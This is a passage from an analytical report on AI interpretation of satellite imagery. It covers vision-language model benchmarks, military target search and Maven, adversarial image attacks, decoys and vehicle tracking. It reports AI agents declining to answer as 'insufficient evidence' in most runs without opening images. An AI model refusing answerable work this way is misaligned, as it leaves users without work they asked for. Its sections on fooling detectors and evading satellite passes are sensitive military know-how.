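| Exact type of site | 87.9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.0 |
| Written description | 90.9 | Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.0 |
| Counting objects | 63.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 40.9 |
| Drawing a box around a named object | 49.9 | GPT-5.4 | 4.7 |
| Purpose of a facility | 66.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.7 |
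| Change between images | 94.4 | GPT-5.4 | 67.6 |
| Questions about noisy images | 80.0 | GPT-4o | 53.9 |
| Rejecting an object that is absent | 99.4 | Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 83.5 |

The description scores can overstate how well a model understands an image, because they measure how closely its wording resembles a reference text. DeepSeek-OCR, a model made for reading printed text, scored 89.1 for description but named the exact type of site only 6% of the time. Accuracy on questions about the type of site is better evidence that a model understands the scene. The best models answer more than four in five of these questions correctly, but do much worse when they have to infer what a facility is for.

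GPT-5.4 also helped write the test by drafting the questions and the phrases naming the objects to locate, which people then checked. Its lead at drawing boxes around those objects (the next model scored 25.8) may partly reflect familiarity with its own wording. In counting, it scored 59.3, slightly below the 61.4 of OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

### Counting and small objects

Deng and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 960 aerial image crops, each with a known number of cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks. Most models counted accurately up to about five objects, then undercounted by increasing amounts, often giving round numbers. On a crop with 33 small vehicles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10. Deng and colleagues call the point where undercounting begins the "counting horizon". It comes at a lower count when the view is large and the objects look small.

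The remedy is to split a view into four whenever the model's answer exceeds five, count the objects in each part, and add up the results. For the 33 vehicles, this gave a total of 30. Cutting every image into a fine grid would work less well, because the models report one or two objects on average in an empty part. With 60 empty parts, that would add about 60 to 120 nonexistent objects. On UHR-Micro, a set of very large images with tiny objects, the full method raised the score for counting across a whole image by 16.8 points, of which splitting contributed 15.6.

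Small objects can also disappear when an image is shrunk to fit the model. Deng and colleagues note that a vision-language model takes in a few million pixels at most, so software shrinks a scene 10,000 pixels wide at least fivefold on each side. A car 15 pixels long is then only two or three pixels long. Their system, GeoScope, addresses this by cropping first. It uses a language model to turn the question into a short program that selects the region to examine, then sends only that region to the vision-language model. The method helped most with questions about one part of an image, where the score on UHR-Micro rose by 36.2 points.

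Models are also weak at judging direction. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered only about two-thirds of questions about the direction from one object to another, even with boxes drawn around both. GeoScope instead calculates the direction from the boxes.

Scores on some counting benchmarks also depend on how readily a model declines to give a number. MME-RealWorld lets models answer that the image does not show the number. This answer was correct for five of 1,226 questions, but the models chose it 18% to 57% of the time. When Deng and colleagues removed the option, Qwen3-VL-8B did as well on its own as it did inside GeoScope.

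Another approach is to run an ordinary detector and draw its boxes on the image before giving it to the language model. Chua, Zolotas and Arana-Catania (2025), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing*, did this with 103 images of aircraft. On images with added noise, the average counting error of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from about 104 aircraft to 11, and that of GPT-4o from 17 to 9. On clean images, GPT-4o's error fell only from 8.5 to 8.3. They did not report the detector's own counts, so the language models may not have improved on them.

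### Comparing two dates

These models used to be bad at finding change. In Danish and colleagues' test, the best of four models scored 21% at spotting changes to farm ponds, about the same as guessing. Strong models can now pick the right description of a change from a short list (94.4% in the table above), but counting what changed is harder.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, tested this on pairs of before-and-after images from 15 disasters, each pair covering a square about 820 m across. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol received the two images, a question and definitions of the terms. The team also fine-tuned, separately for each question, four models pre-trained on overhead images, and built its own system, SIREN. The table gives the average error in the count per image pair.

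| Count | SIREN | Best fine-tuned overhead model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 2.90 | 3.15 | 4.74 | 5.97 | 9.31 |
| Destroyed buildings | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Blocked road segments | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| Destroyed buildings among trees | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.28 |

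On damaged buildings, Claude Opus 5.5 had about half the error of always answering zero, and it beat every fine-tuned model on blocked roads and destroyed homes without task-specific training. This is a large advance on GPT-4V, although the two studies measured error differently. But on destroyed buildings among trees, which few images contain, always answering zero had slightly less error than Claude and about a quarter of the error of GPT-6.1 Sol. When most images don't contain what the user is looking for, false alarms can add more error than the model removes by finding real cases.

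SIREN does better by splitting the task into steps. A detector finds the buildings and roads in the earlier image, and small classifiers compare the two dates to judge which are damaged or blocked. A short program then combines these results. To count damaged buildings with no clear road nearby, for example, it selects the damaged buildings, removes any within 40 m of a clear road and counts the rest. It stores the result of each step, so a user can see which buildings it counted.

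Reusing the detections also saves time. Gupta and colleagues estimate that answering eight questions about 100 square kilometres would take SIREN 1.6 minutes, Claude 1.5 hours and GPT-6.1 Sol four hours. But the team wrote the programs by hand for the main tests, so SIREN's scores don't reflect mistakes a language model might make when translating a user's question into a program.

### Agents that choose images and measure

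All the models described so far receive an image that somebody else chose. An agent is a language model that can also use tools. If a user asks whether a reservoir has shrunk, the agent can search an archive for cloud-free images from the right years, run software that outlines the water, calculate the area on each date and write a short report.

Google's version is part of Earth AI, a family of models for satellite images, population and the environment. *Earth AI* (2025) describes an agent powered by Gemini, Google's general model, that combines these models with maps and other data. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) adds packaged sets of skills for particular fields and a planning step before the agent starts work. It also introduces a test that varies how many kinds of tool a question needs and checks the answers against those computed by a fixed program.

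*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) tested twelve agents on raw satellite archives. In each test, the agent received the files for one of 56 sites, from satellites that together cover 1984 to 2026, and had a programming environment and an hour to work. It had to remove clouds, reconcile the different sensors and answer questions such as whether a lake had shrunk. An answer counted as right only if the agent got it right in three separate attempts.

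The best four agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored between 81.0% and 85.4%. The weakest, GPT-6 Luna, scored 18.6%, less than the 23.9% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. Most of the difficulty came from interpreting the imagery. The six leading agents correctly answered 92.0% of questions whose answers they could calculate directly from the data, but only 61.1% of those that required them to map something themselves, such as forest loss.

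On one group of mapping questions, three OpenAI agents responded in 46% to 67% of their runs that the evidence was insufficient, usually without opening any images. When they did answer, they were right at least 85% of the time. Declining is safer than guessing, but it leaves the user without an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the data from one satellite, mostly by scaling its readings by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, although nothing had changed on the ground. Data from other satellites in the archive revealed the problem, but 53.5% of the previously correct answers became wrong and followed the altered data. Real sensors have drifted in similar ways, and one ageing instrument made vegetation appear to be dying. The test covers slow changes to land, so it provides little evidence of how well agents would track ships or vehicles.

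### Google Earth AI on Vantor's archive

These tools have already reached government users. Vantor's *The Future of Geospatial AI, Now* (2026) describes how the company is adding Google's Earth AI models to its data platform, Tensorglobe, and its monitoring product, Sentry. The models work with Vantor's archive of 30 cm images, which the company calls the largest in the industry. Vantor says it is the first company of its kind able to run them inside classified and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. A government can therefore analyse its secret images together with commercial ones without sending data to outside networks.

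By March 2026, Sentry included SigLIP, a contrastive image-text model, and OWL-ViT, which draws boxes around objects that the user describes in words. Analysts can use them to search for types of objects that nobody has trained a detector to find. Vantor was still adding the agents that would combine their results. The company also used Earth AI to assess tornado damage in Indiana that month.

Vantor gives no error rates. It reports that in one demonstration the system identified the ships at an international naval gathering, and the exact models of the aircraft on board, without having been trained for the task. That is probably easier than identifying an unannounced deployment, because the list of ships attending such an event is often public. One of the company's sample questions is "Why did several vessels suddenly leave port at the same time?" An image can show that the berths are empty,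 but the ships may have left because of an exercise, a storm or an order, and the analyst needs other information to determine which.

### A first reading and its risks

People with no training in reading satellite images can now use a model to get a usable first reading. They can learn whether an image probably shows a port, a barracks or a radar site, whether something obvious has changed since an earlier date, and which images in a large collection deserve a closer look. The tests above support these uses, especially when the image is sharp and the user asks about one small area at a time.

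The main risk is a confident wrong answer that the user cannot check. Someone who cannot recognise small vehicles from above has no reason to doubt a count of 10 when there are 33. The models also tend to undercount crowded scenes and report objects in empty ones, so a user comparing a busy base with a quiet one would see less difference than there is.

A model's stated confidence partly predicts whether its answer is right. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a randomly chosen right answer from Claude Opus 5.5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal. Among the twelve agents, this figure ranged from 63% to 85%. Models also differ in how reliably they recognise when clouds or gaps leave too little data for any conclusion. On such questions, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 36 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in only five.

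A user can lower the risk by cropping the image before asking for a count, and by asking for a box around each object as well as a total. A system such as SIREN makes checking easier by showing which buildings it selected. The user still has to judge whether each building is damaged, and Gupta and colleagues advise using SIREN's estimates to support expert assessment, particularly in deciding where help goes.

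## Finding and identifying military equipment

A search for military equipment starts with thousands of square kilometres to cover, no particular image to examine, and no knowledge of where a target may be. Detectors can save analysts many hours, but the usefulness of their alerts depends as much on how rare the targets are as on how good the detector is.

### From image tiles to a located report

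Software first cuts the images of a region into tiles and slides a small window across each tile. Neighbouring windows overlap, so an object on the edge of one window lies well inside the next. A detector trained on labelled examples gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real targets.

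One object usually triggers alerts in several windows, so the software merges neighbouring alerts into one candidate and ranks the candidates by score. A person then checks each candidate, both close up and with its surroundings, and accepts or rejects it. Every pixel has a latitude and longitude, so the position of an accepted candidate is known. The report on it also gives the time of the image, the sensor, the object's general class or exact type, and how sure the reviewer is.

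A search is much harder than a benchmark because the detector must classify many more image windows. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors, or about nine per square kilometre, in 10,000 square kilometres of images with a ground sample distance of 0.5 m. It would classify nearly nine million windows, almost none of which would contain a target.

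### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an area of A square kilometres contains T real targets. A detector with recall R finds R × T of them. If it also produces F false alarms per square kilometre, it adds F × A false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is therefore

precision = (R × T) / (R × T + F × A)

If a detector searches 100,000 square kilometres, an area a little larger than Portugal, for 50 missile launchers, with a recall of 0.9 and 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre, it would find 45 launchers and raise 1,000 false alarms. Only 4% of its alerts would be real. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the search.

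| Search | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Recall raised to 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| False alarms cut to 0.0001 per km² | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Only 5,000 km² near known bases, where 40 of the launchers are | 36 | 50 | 42% |

Perfect recall would barely improve a detector's precision, but with a hundredfold cut in false alarms, most of the places it flags would contain launchers instead of being empty. Searching only near known bases raises the same detector's precision tenfold but misses any launcher that has moved somewhere unexpected.

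Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by A shows that precision depends on the density of targets, T / A, not on the size of the area. For half the alerts to be real in this example, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 2,200 square kilometres.

A human reviewer who accepts 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones passes on about 41 launchers and 10 false alerts, a precision of 80%. Checking all the alerts would take nearly nine hours, assuming 30 seconds for each. A mediocre detector with a careful reviewer can produce a good report if the reviewer has enough time and can tell a launcher from a lorry.

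### The search for Chinese air-defence sites

Researchers at the University of Missouri measured how much time this saves. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for positions prepared for firing missiles at aircraft. A public list gave 14 sites in the area, and they found two more.

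Three students with several hundred hours' experience of satellite images searched by eye, taking 60 hours on average and finding 12 to 15 of the 16 sites. A neural network trained on 94 sites elsewhere in China reduced the area that people had to inspect to about 2,100 candidate locations, covering about 135 square kilometres in total. Four people who had never worked with satellite images reviewed these candidates after an hour's briefing. They took 42 minutes on average, or just over a second per candidate. Their combined score for recall and precision was 89.9%, compared with 90.0% for the students who searched by eye. Over the same area, the assisted search was 81 times faster.

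Two more experienced reviewers found 15 sites with no false alarms. Nobody using the network could have found the sixteenth site, because the software that merged the network's alerts discarded isolated ones as noise. The network had detected the site with 99.999% confidence, but only in one window.

The 81-fold saving counts only the reviewers' time, not the work of collecting labelled sites and training and running the network. The total of 16 may also be too low, because it omits any site that was absent from the public list and missed by every searcher. The network found sites rather than weapons, and a single image often cannot show whether a site is in use, because crews move missiles between sites or store them in nearby buildings.

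In tests with four images without a missile site for every image with one, the network had an average accuracy of 98.2%. In the real search, less than 1% of the candidates it flagged were missile sites. Cannaday and colleagues later searched the same area with a newer network, then added separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles and combined the results.

| Search | Candidates | Real sites among them | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 km² |
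|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | About 2,100 | 15 | 0.7% | 23 |
| 2020 network | 354 | 16 | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| 2020 network with parts, best result that kept every site | 55 | 16 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 2020 network with parts, best overall score | 26 | 15 | 58% | 0.1 |

False alarms fell about 190-fold from the first row to the last, so the hundredfold cut in the worked example is achievable for some targets. The last two rows are probably optimistic, because the team tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on the same 16 sites. The method also needs a target made of several recognisable parts close together, so it has much less to combine when the target is a lone launcher parked at the edge of a wood.

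### Maven's accuracy and use

Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in images, began with drone video. Its first users, special operators in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Maven team began training models on satellite photographs in 2020.

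That summer, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the whole process in an exercise in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After the soldiers confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. From 2022 the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day.

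The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Kyiv Independent relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow. The figures do not include a false alarm rate, so the share of Maven's alerts that were real can't be calculated from them. They also compare people and software on images both examined. Analysts with time for only half the images would identify 42% of the tanks, fewer than the 60% identified by software that examines every image. By these figures, people do better only if they can examine more than about 71% of the images, or 36% in snow.

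Maven has since spread quickly. The Pentagon official James Mazol said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, about 340 a day. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in 2025.

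These figures show how much the military uses Maven and how fast it can work, but not how often it is right. In March 2026, Air Force Times still relied on the 2024 figures for Maven's accuracy. The number of strikes is poor evidence of how well Maven finds things in images, because it also draws on radar signals and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Many Iranian targets were also fixed installations, which are much easier to find than camouflaged vehicles.

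Independent evidence on accuracy is less favourable, though it concerns early use. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced AI, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. Shabibi's parallel article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, so the rise does not prove that Maven caused the deaths, but it counts against the claim that better detection had already made strikes safer.

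A correct detection can still lead to a deadly mistake if the information about the site is out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school had once been part of a naval compound, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed people, not AI, while members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the target and whether anyone had checked it.

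That check weakens when alerts arrive quickly. One officer described approving Maven's suggestions rapidly: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The Missouri reviewers worked about as fast, but they rejected nearly everything, and their mistakes had no consequences.

### What 98% on MSTAR shows

Reading radar images takes long training, so software that could identify vehicles in them would replace a scarce skill. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images of military vehicles that US government laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT, an open-weight vision-language model, to describe the vehicles (*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2026). They report 98% accuracy on details such as whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks and whether it can cross water.

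The 98% is close to the best single result, and three training runs averaged 97.7%. Every vehicle type had one fixed caption, such as "BMP-2, a tracked amphibious infantry fighting vehicle", so once the model had predicted the type, the rest of the caption followed, and it did not assess each quality separately. When Ramirez and colleagues asked it whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated a caption from its training.

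Identifying the type was also easier than it would be in the field. The test had 11 classes, including a bulldozer and a simple geometric test object. Each class was a single physical object, which appeared in both the training and test images. The radar viewed it from 17 degrees above the horizontal for training and 15 degrees for testing, and each image was centred on it. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognise the same object from almost the same angle, not whether it can recognise another tank of the same type with different fittings, parked among trees.

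In most of its errors, the model confused the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, two vehicle types whose images came from the same collection and had been through the same conversion program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned traces of that processing. If so, it could distinguish these two types from the other nine without using the shape of the vehicles, and new images would lack those traces.

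A vehicle classifier also has to reject things that are not vehicles. If an analyst gave this model the 1,045 alerts from the worked example, it would probably assign one of its 11 captions to each of the 1,000 false alarms, because it was not trained to output "none of these". It could help identify a vehicle that somebody has already found, but not find one or remove false alarms from a list of alerts.

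The gain in accuracy over older methods is small. In 2017, Marcum and colleagues had already cited a 96% result on MSTAR from a much simpler method. The change in cost is more important. Ramirez and colleagues adjusted parameters amounting to less than 0.1% of the model's size, using one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory and only two passes through the 3,112 training images. They estimate that training the full model on rented machines would cost more than $800.

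Newer collections are broader. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined eight radar datasets, including MSTAR and a 2025 set with 40 vehicle classes, into about 1.7 million image-text pairs. They wrote many of the captions by filling templates with existing labels, so the captions add varied wording more than new information about the vehicles.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

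Forces can reduce a detector's precision with camouflage, which lowers recall, or with decoys, which add false alarms. A change of background alone can also have a large effect, as when Maven's figure dropped from about 60% to 30% in snow. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, even though his drones see vehicles from much closer than any satellite. Airwars lists dense foliage, decoys and desert terrain that the weather can change abruptly among the things that hinder Maven.

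Decoys reduce the precision of good detectors more than that of poor ones. Suppose the hiding side deploys 100 dummy launchers, and each detector mistakes 90 of them for real ones. The better detector in the worked example now returns 45 real launchers, 10 ordinary false alarms and 90 dummies, so its precision falls from 82% to 31%. The poorer detector's precision falls only from 4.3% to 4.0%, because it already had 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers are also less help against dummies, which are much harder to reject than barns.

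An altered or "adversarial" image exploits the way a detector adds up evidence. As a simplified case, take a detector that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and sums the results. A lorry in a 0.3 m image covers about 400 pixels. If the average weight is 0.05 in size, and an opponent changes every pixel by 0.05 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) in whichever direction lowers the sum, the total falls by

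400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

If the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the window contains a lorry, this lowers the detector's confidence from 90% to about 77%. A change of 0.2 per pixel lowers it to about 14%. Random noise of the same size would have little effect, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Real detectors are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

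On the military images of Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 72% of questions correctly when the images had added noise and 83% when random parts were masked. An opponent would choose which parts to cover, so tests with random damage provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

Hiding a vehicle from a detector by changing the image's pixels requires access to the file before the analyst sees it. Painting or laying a pattern on the vehicle itself is harder, because the pattern has to work through haze, in shadow and from different viewing angles, and details smaller than a pixel blur together. The hiding side also has to guess which detector the searcher uses. Open weights make this easier by letting it test patterns against a widely used backbone.

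To counter deception, searchers can train a detector on camouflaged and altered examples, or require two different models to agree, though this lowers recall. They can also use other sensors, since multispectral images can reveal camouflage netting and a dummy that looks right in a photograph may lack the heat or radio signals of a working launcher. Combining detections of several parts of a site, as Cannaday and colleagues did, forces the other side to build a whole false site instead of one false vehicle.

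Human review helps with decoys and odd-looking patterns, but it can't recover a target that the detector missed. In the Missouri search, people saw only 0.15% of the ground that the network processed. Searchers can guard against missed targets by having people check a random sample of the discarded images.

A system's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 a US Air Force official said that an experimental targeting system had been about 25% accurate in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. The official blamed the training data.

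### Who gains from automated search

Automated search lowers the skill barrier more than the access or speed barriers, and it saves the most labour when the search area is large.

A small state now needs much less skill to find fixed sites such as air-defence positions and airfields. Marcum and colleagues needed fewer than 100 labelled sites and reviewers with an hour's briefing, and collections of labelled military aircraft and vehicles are now public. The state still has to pay for images. At an assumed $5 per square kilometre, covering 100,000 square kilometres once in high resolution costs $500,000. The state would therefore search the whole area rarely and a few places often, and it would find targets faster only if they stayed in place.

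An armed group usually cares about a much smaller area, where automation adds little. The Missouri students covered about 1,500 square kilometres an hour by eye, so one person could search a single district for large sites in about an hour without AI. Searching for small vehicles would take longer, but a few trained people could still manage it. The group's main barriers are still access to recent, sharp images, which a detector does not supply, and the time those images take to arrive.

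Of the three, individuals gain the most skill. With a public detector and the older images on mapping websites, a person with no training can search for large fixed sites, a task that once took days of skilled work. Identifying the exact type of a vehicle still takes expertise, and current images of a large area cost more than most people can afford. Individuals also seldom have a second sensor or a colleague to help check a find, so they are the most likely of the three to mistake a disused site for an active one or a dummy for real equipment.

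## Following military movements over time

A detector that finds an air-defence site or a row of tanks gives its position at one moment. An analyst needs many images of the same places to learn whether a brigade has left its barracks or where a missile launcher went after leaving its base. How much those images can show depends on how often satellites pass and how far vehicles can drive between passes.

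### From single images to a record of activity

Software first aligns the images so that each pixel covers the same piece of ground on every date. If the alignment is off by 3 metres, a parked lorry 3 metres wide would fall completely outside its earlier outline, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show one lorry gone and another arrived. A different viewing angle causes similar errors because tall objects lean a different way. ICEYE reduces the problem by repeatedly flying satellites along the same path over the ground. After international monitoring under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran ended in October 2025, the company imaged nine damaged Iranian sites daily from the same angle, according to SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026).

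The simplest form of change detection subtracts one aligned image from another and flags the pixels whose brightness has changed most, so it also flags moved shadows, melted snow and harvested fields. Newer methods compare the features that a neural network extracts from each image. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CACo, which computes the differences at several scales and turns them into a map of long-term change. Training such a network usually requires pairs of images in which people have marked the changes. Changen2, another model in the survey, avoids much of that labour by generating a series of artificial images from a single real one, with the changes already labelled.

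At a working base, where vehicles come and go all day, a map of every change is of little use. Analysts instead count objects on each date and compare the count with the normal pattern for that place. A common measure is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is today's count, m is the average and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. If an airfield normally has 20 aircraft with a standard deviation of 4, a count of 32 gives z = 3. Where counts follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a value above 3 about once in 740 days. An agency that checks 200 sites daily would still get about 100 such alerts a year, or two a week. It could remove most of them by waiting for a second unusual day, at the cost of a day's delay.

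Counting errors matter less when the error rate stays constant. A detector that always finds 83% of aircraft would report 17 instead of 20 and 27 instead of 32, so the rise of about 60% still shows. Comparisons become misleading when recall, the share of objects the detector finds, changes with the weather. If recall fell from 60% to 30% in snow, as Maven's reported accuracy did, a depot that held 40 tanks throughout would appear to hold 24 on a clear day and 12 after a snowfall.

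An unusual count can prompt a request for a sharper image or a different sensor. Operators find it hard to redirect a whole constellation quickly enough to follow a moving target. SpaceNews describes a planning tool from the US company Auria Space that arranges handovers between satellites and coordinates their sensors.

### The chance of imaging a halted unit

A column that halts for two hours may leave before any satellite takes a usable picture. Let λ be the number of looks per hour, d the hours the unit stays, and p the chance that one look succeeds. The unit gets λd looks on average, and λdp of them succeed. If the looks come at random times and are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is

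P = 1 − exp(−λdp)

Chang Guang claims a revisit rate of 38 looks a day, or 1.58 an hour. With a two-hour halt and p = 0.5, λdp is also 1.58, and the chance is 79%. The table keeps p at 0.5 and varies λ and d.

| Looks per day | 30-minute halt | 2-hour halt | 12-hour halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (Chang Guang's claim) | 33% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 15 (Vantor's claim) | 14% | 46% | 98% |
| 6 (Apollo Mapping's upper figure for Chang Guang's satellites) | 6% | 22% | 78% |

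Real looks are not independent. Evenly spaced passes would give better odds than the formula does, since one pass every 38 minutes would give a two-hour halt at least three looks and at least an 88% chance of being seen. In practice, passes bunch together. A single satellite at Jilin-1's altitude can return to the same ground track only once every few days, according to New Space Economy, so the constellation's frequent visits depend on many satellites in different orbital planes. Satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, the usual choice for optical imaging, also cross each place at fixed local times, so a commander who knows the timetable can move between passes.

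Cloud is a bigger problem for the assumption that looks are independent. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that night and cloud leave optical satellites able to see the ground about 30% of the time over land. Suppose a detector finds the unit in 80% of usable images. If every look had a separate 30% chance of clear daylight, p, the chance that a single look finds the unit, would be 0.24, and 38 looks a day would catch a two-hour halt 53% of the time. But cloud cover rarely changes every half hour. If conditions stay the same throughout the halt, the chance of catching it drops to 28%.

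Watching several places at once is harder still. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather for 2021 at four US submarine and bomber bases and found that all four had daylight and little enough cloud at the same time in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

### How quickly a trail is lost

Once a satellite has imaged a vehicle, the search area starts to grow. A vehicle free to move in any direction at speed v could, after t hours, be anywhere within

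A = π(vt)²

A vehicle moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of 314 km² after 15 minutes and 5,027 km² after an hour. Doubling the gap between images quadruples the area. Even with Chang Guang's 38 looks a day, equally spaced, the area would be about 2,000 km² by the next pass.

Roads shrink the search, since few heavy vehicles can cross open country at that speed. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) gives an average density for China's standard roads of 0.17 km per square kilometre. At that density, the 314 km² search area contains about 53 km of road and the 5,027 km² area about 850 km. On one road with no junctions, the vehicle would be somewhere on an 80 km stretch after an hour. But roads also carry other traffic, and the next image may show dozens of lorries of about the same size.

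Some of Chang Guang's satellites record video for up to two minutes, long enough for a vehicle at 40 km/h to travel 1.3 km. The footage gives the vehicle's speed and heading, which narrow the search for it until it reaches a junction.

Ordinary SAR images smear moving vehicles, but another radar mode, the ground moving target indicator (GMTI), detects the movement. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, explain that an echo from a vehicle moving towards or away from the radar returns at a slightly different frequency, so software can discard the echoes from stationary ground. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite moves at several kilometres per second, over a thousand times faster than a lorry at 20 km/h. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at 8 km/h, according to Fetter and Sankaran. When a vehicle stops, it disappears from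 GMTI, and operators have to look for it in an ordinary radar image.

Drones can keep a vehicle in view continuously, so the search area does not grow. In peacetime, flying them over another state violates its airspace, and in wartime air defences can shoot them down. According to SpaceNews, the US Army has also tried a high-altitude balloon from Urban Sky that sends detections to operators in under three minutes. In three minutes, a vehicle at 40 km/h can travel 2 km, which leaves a search area of about 13 km².

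### Ships that broadcast no position

Ships are easier to follow than lorries because they are larger, they stand out against water, and most big ones broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). To find ships that do not broadcast, software detects every ship in a satellite image, estimates where each broadcasting ship was at that moment, and pairs the two lists, leaving the ships with no matching broadcast. A ship at 15 knots moves about 4.6 km in ten minutes, so in a crowded strait the software could match an old broadcast to the wrong ship.

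*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared satellite images of coastal waters worldwide from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking data. The tracking data omitted 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. A vessel can be missing because its crew switched off the transmitter, the law did not require one, or reception was poor. The study mapped past activity, so its results came too late to intercept any of the vessels.

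Systems in use since 2025 shorten the delay. The Marshall Islands, with 181 km² of land and about two million km² of surrounding water, ran a 12-day campaign against illegal fishing that combined radar and optical images with ships' broadcasts. Software from Starboard Maritime Intelligence, a New Zealand company, searched for long voyages, transfers of cargo at sea and conflicting identities, then sent likely targets to patrol aircraft in flight. SpaceNews reports that the campaign detected 43 vessels, confirmed six high-priority targets and verified targets in five hours, whereas detection previously took days. At 15 knots a ship travels about 140 km in five hours and over 1,300 km in two days, so the shorter delay probably determines whether an aircraft can find it. The figures do not include how many vessels the campaign missed or how many of the six had broken the law.

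Safran's HyperReveal, a detection system that imagery analysts helped to train, classified nearly 4,000 vessels across 1,600 km² in under eight minutes for a US defence customer. At 2.5 vessels per square kilometre, the area was probably a busy port or anchorage. SpaceNews gives no recall or precision, so the result shows only the system's speed. At 200 km² a minute, one such system would need about a week to process a single image of all the Marshall Islands' waters, which is why operators use vessels' broadcasts and past behaviour to choose where to look.

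A satellite in geosynchronous orbit stays over the same region of the Earth, so it can follow a target without the gaps between passes that lower satellites leave. Chen, in *3 satellites to track all?*, reports that a Chinese radar satellite in this orbit, 35,800 km up, followed a moving Japanese-flagged tanker in the South China Sea. The tanker was about 340 m long and 60 m wide, comparable to an aircraft carrier. Its outline covers roughly 450 times the area of an 18-metre missile launcher, so the demonstration is good evidence that such satellites can track large warships but little evidence that they can track vehicles.

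Satellites still cannot track submerged submarines. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 0.1 to 0.2 m, and Fetter and Sankaran conclude that radar satellites might detect them only if the operator already knew where to point the beam. A submarine at a depth of 100 m and a speed of 5 knots would produce nothing to detect.

### Counts at bases and warning of a build-up

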